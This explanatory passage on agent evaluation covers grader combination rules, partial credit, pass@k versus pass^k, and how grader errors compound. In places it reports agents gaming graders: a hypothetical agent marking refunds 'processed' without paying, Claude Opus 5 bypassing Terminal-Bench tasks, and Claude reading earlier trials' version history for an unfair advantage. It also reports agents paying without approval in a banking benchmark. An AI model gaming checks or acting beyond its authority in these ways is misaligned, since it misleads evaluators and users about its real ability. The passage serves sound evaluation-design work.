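Let c be 1 if a grader passes the trial and 0 if it fails it, and let each grader have a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The three kinds of rule in Anthropic's guide can then take these forms:

- *All must pass.* The trial passes only if every c is 1.
- *Weighted threshold.* The trial passes if Σwc ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold the developer chooses.
- *Required checks plus a weighted remainder.* The trial scores 0 if it fails a required check. Otherwise it scores Σwc.

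For the refund task, suppose the shop gives the state check a weight of 0.4, the tool-call check 0.3, the rubric 0.2 and the turn limit 0.1. It sets the threshold at 0.7 and requires both the state check and the tool-call check to pass.

| Trial | All must pass | Weighted threshold | Required plus remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right, but in eleven turns | Fail | Pass (0.9) | 0.9 |
| Refund without verifying the customer | Fail | Pass (0.7) | 0 |
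| Pleasant conversation, no refund | Fail | Fail (0.3) | 0 |

Only the last rule separates the slow agent from the careless one. A threshold of τ = 0.75 would also fail the careless agent, because a trial can't reach the threshold without passing every grader whose weight is more than 1 − τ. But making the check required is safer, since someone may later change the weights without noticing the effect.

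Developers should also test how their software applies a rule. Harbor's *Reward Kit*, a toolkit for writing graders, gives an example with scores of 0.75 for correctness, 1.0 for structure and 0.6 for quality. The total is 0 if all three must pass, but 0.78 as a weighted average in which correctness counts double. According to Harbor's *Judge Criteria*, the toolkit's "required-pass" rule accepts any score above zero, so a required criterion rated 2 out of 5 passes, because the toolkit converts that rating to 0.25. If a call to the judge times out, the affected criteria get 0, and the whole trial fails if all criteria must pass.

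### What combining graders does to errors

Suppose two graders both check whether the customer got the money. Each passes 10% of failed trials and fails 5% of successful ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 5% |
| Both must pass | 0.10² = 1% | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% |
| Either is enough | 1 − 0.90² = 19% | 0.05² = 0.25% |

Requiring both reduces false passes this much only if each grader can catch the same failure. The four graders in the refund task mostly check different things. If the agent skips the identity check but does everything else well, only the tool-call check is likely to catch it, so adding a rubric for tone hardly helps. False fails still accumulate. If all four graders must pass a trial and each wrongly fails 5% of good trials, about 18.5% of good trials fail.

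Shared blind spots weaken the gain even when both graders check the same thing. If both read the refunds table, and the agent can write "processed" there without paying, both will pass the same false refunds. For two graders with the same false-pass rate f, and a correlation φ between their false passes:

P(both pass a failed trial) = f² + φf(1 − f)

With f = 10%, this is 1% if the errors are unrelated (φ = 0) and 10% if they are identical (φ = 1).

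Kohli (2026) measured such correlations in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which would give the two refund graders a joint false-pass rate of 4.5% instead of 1%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply.

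People also disagreed about many of these sentences, and judging sentences is very different from grading an agent, so the correlation for refund judges could be higher or lower. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem with judges that compare answers. Ten open-weight models provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family or the prompt style didn't eliminate the shared errors. Checking the payment provider's records would probably add more to a judge's verdict than having a second judge read the same transcript.

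### Partial credit

An all-or-nothing grader gives the same 0 to an agent that did most of a long job and to one that did nothing. Shi and colleagues at Scale AI found an example in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One of them, task 010, involves ten files. The agent has to go through emails, pick out the right approval letter from several misleading ones and put together a checklist, but the grader makes only one comparison with a reference file. On the public leaderboard, a state-of-the-art model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1.

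The grader may still have been right, because a stronger model can fail a task that weaker ones pass, and Shi and colleagues don't report what mistake the model made. One wrong entry may make the checklist useless to someone who relies on it. The task is also unusual for this benchmark, which averages 27.25 checkpoints per task and has published partial scores. Scale sells evaluation and training data, so it benefits if developers think public graders are inadequate. Still, a score of 0 alone doesn't show whether the model made one mistake or never found the letter.

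Partial credit is most informative when few agents finish their tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided 46 long command-line tasks into weighted subtasks and tested 17 models. Only 6.4% of runs reached the pass threshold of 95% of the available points, while 62.8% earned some credit without passing. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but came close on five, which a pass rate alone would not show. The pass rate also depends on the threshold. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of tasks at the 95% threshold but only 19.6% when a pass required every point.

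But an agent can earn points for easy steps without finishing the task. If the refund task gave equal credit for opening the ticket, finding the order, reading the policy, writing to the customer and paying the refund, an agent could score 80% without returning any money. Shi and colleagues report that blank templates and unedited files scored over 80% with some weak graders.

They also tested graders for 38 office tasks from Scale's own training dataset by changing the most important number in each finished document. None failed the damaged document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but reduced the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the many correct items outweighed it.

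Uneven weights help with this. Li, Li and colleagues gave most of the weight to harder hidden tests and little to checks of file formats and simple examples. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, gives the largest weights to safety checks so that routine work can't hide an unsafe action. But failing even a heavily weighted check only lowers the score, so Shi and colleagues recommend a check that the agent must pass for any fact that would make the document useless if it were wrong.

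Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, applied this approach to 50 simulated banking tasks. A failed mandatory requirement reduces the score to zero, as it did in all 41 trials where the audit found that an agent had paid without approval or paid the wrong amount. The zero also hides whatever the agent did correctly. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, rejected a similar rule for this reason and adopted a softer penalty. Developers can instead use the required checks to decide whether an agent passes and publish the partial score separately.

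Partial credit and completion rate can rank agents differently. In one *OSWorld 2.0* comparison, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Opus is the better choice for someone who needs the work finished, but GPT-5.5 might be more useful to someone who plans to complete the job themselves.

### Success at least once and success every time

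With several trials per task, developers can ask whether the agent ever succeeds or whether it always does. *pass@k* is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent succeeds on a task with probability p and the attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

pass@k and pass^k both equal p when k = 1. Sierra introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 because a customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. pass@k suits jobs where one success is enough and someone can recognise it, such as writing several patches and keeping the one that works.

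Developers estimate both from n trials with c successes. They take every possible set of k trials and count the share with at least one success, or with only successes:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or 96%, and pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%.

Pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task, is calculated for each task and then averaged, because the overall success rate isn't enough to determine it. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 42%. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the rest has the same overall rate, but its pass^3 is 56%.

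The differences can be large in practice. These are Rupawalla's results for full passes on 25 tasks in which the agent works with a simulated bank employee, with eight attempts at each:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once but none of them every time. GPT-6.1 Sol passed only 14 at least once, but it passed five of those in all eight attempts. A bank that wanted an agent for routine work would care more about how many tasks the agent passes every time.

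Each task counts for four points here, so small differences in score mean little. Passing all eight trials doesn't prove that an agent is reliable, since an agent with a 90% success rate does so 43% of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that the usual estimate of a task's uncertainty drops to zero when all its trials pass or all fail, even though the true success rate may be between 0% and 100%.

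### How grader errors compound

Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an agent never succeeds and the grader passes 5% of its attempts, independently each time. On ten attempts it scores:

pass@10 = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If another agent always succeeds but the grader wrongly fails 5% of its attempts, it scores:

pass^10 = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

The more repeated attempts an agent must pass, the more accurate the grader has to be. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts and passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of tasks (pass^20), while Kimi-K3 fell from 57.4% to 17.6%. An attempt had to pass every code-based check to count as a success. If such a grader wrongly failed 1% of good attempts at random, a perfect agent would score only 82% on pass^20.

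The rule for combining graders therefore matters more when developers use these measures. With one of the two refund graders described above, an agent that never succeeds scores 65% on pass@10. Requiring a pass from both graders cuts this to about 10%, but it also lowers a perfect agent's pass^10 from 60% to 36%. Strict combinations therefore suit pass@k, but when developers use pass^k, someone should review the failures before they count. How developers score runs that cheated also matters more for pass@k, because a single bypass can pass the task.

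A further problem arises when the same grader chooses which attempt to use. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and the grader passes every success and 5% of failures, only about half of the passes are real:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 51%

Trying again until something passes doesn't improve these odds. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this on short programming problems, using a fuller set of tests to find false passes. Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. When false passes carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any grader with false passes.

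### Flaws that repeat on every attempt

These calculations assume that the grader's errors are independent, as when a judge gives different verdicts on identical work. A wrong answer key isn't random in this way, because it fails the same correct answer every time. The table compares random errors with flaws in 5 of 100 tasks that affect every attempt:

| Agent and error | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
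|---|---|---|---|
| Never succeeds; 5% random false passes | 5% | 40% | About 0% |
| Never succeeds; five tasks always pass | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Always succeeds; 5% random false fails | 95% | About 100% | 60% |
| Always succeeds; five tasks always fail | 95% | 95% | 95% |

More attempts neither compound a fixed flaw nor average it out. The pass@1 column doesn't show which kind of error is present. Correcting pass@1 for the grader's known error rates wouldn't give the right pass@10 or pass^10, because those depend on how the errors are spread across tasks.

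Results for each task do show whether the grader's errors are random or come from fixed flaws. If the agent that never succeeds attempts each of the 100 tasks ten times, either kind of error produces about 50 false passes. Random errors spread them over roughly 40 tasks, while fixed flaws put all 50 in five tasks. Reading one transcript from each of those five may be enough to find the flaws.

Some flaws are present in a task on every attempt but affect only the attempts in which the agent finds them, so more attempts give it more chances to find one. When Claude Opus 5 attacked Terminal-Bench, for example, the share of tasks it bypassed at least once in three attempts was well above its success rate on a single attempt.

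The environment can also make attempts depend on one another. If several trials fail because the computer runs out of memory, they are effectively one failure counted several times. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Resetting the environment before each attempt prevents this, but it does not correct a wrong answer key.
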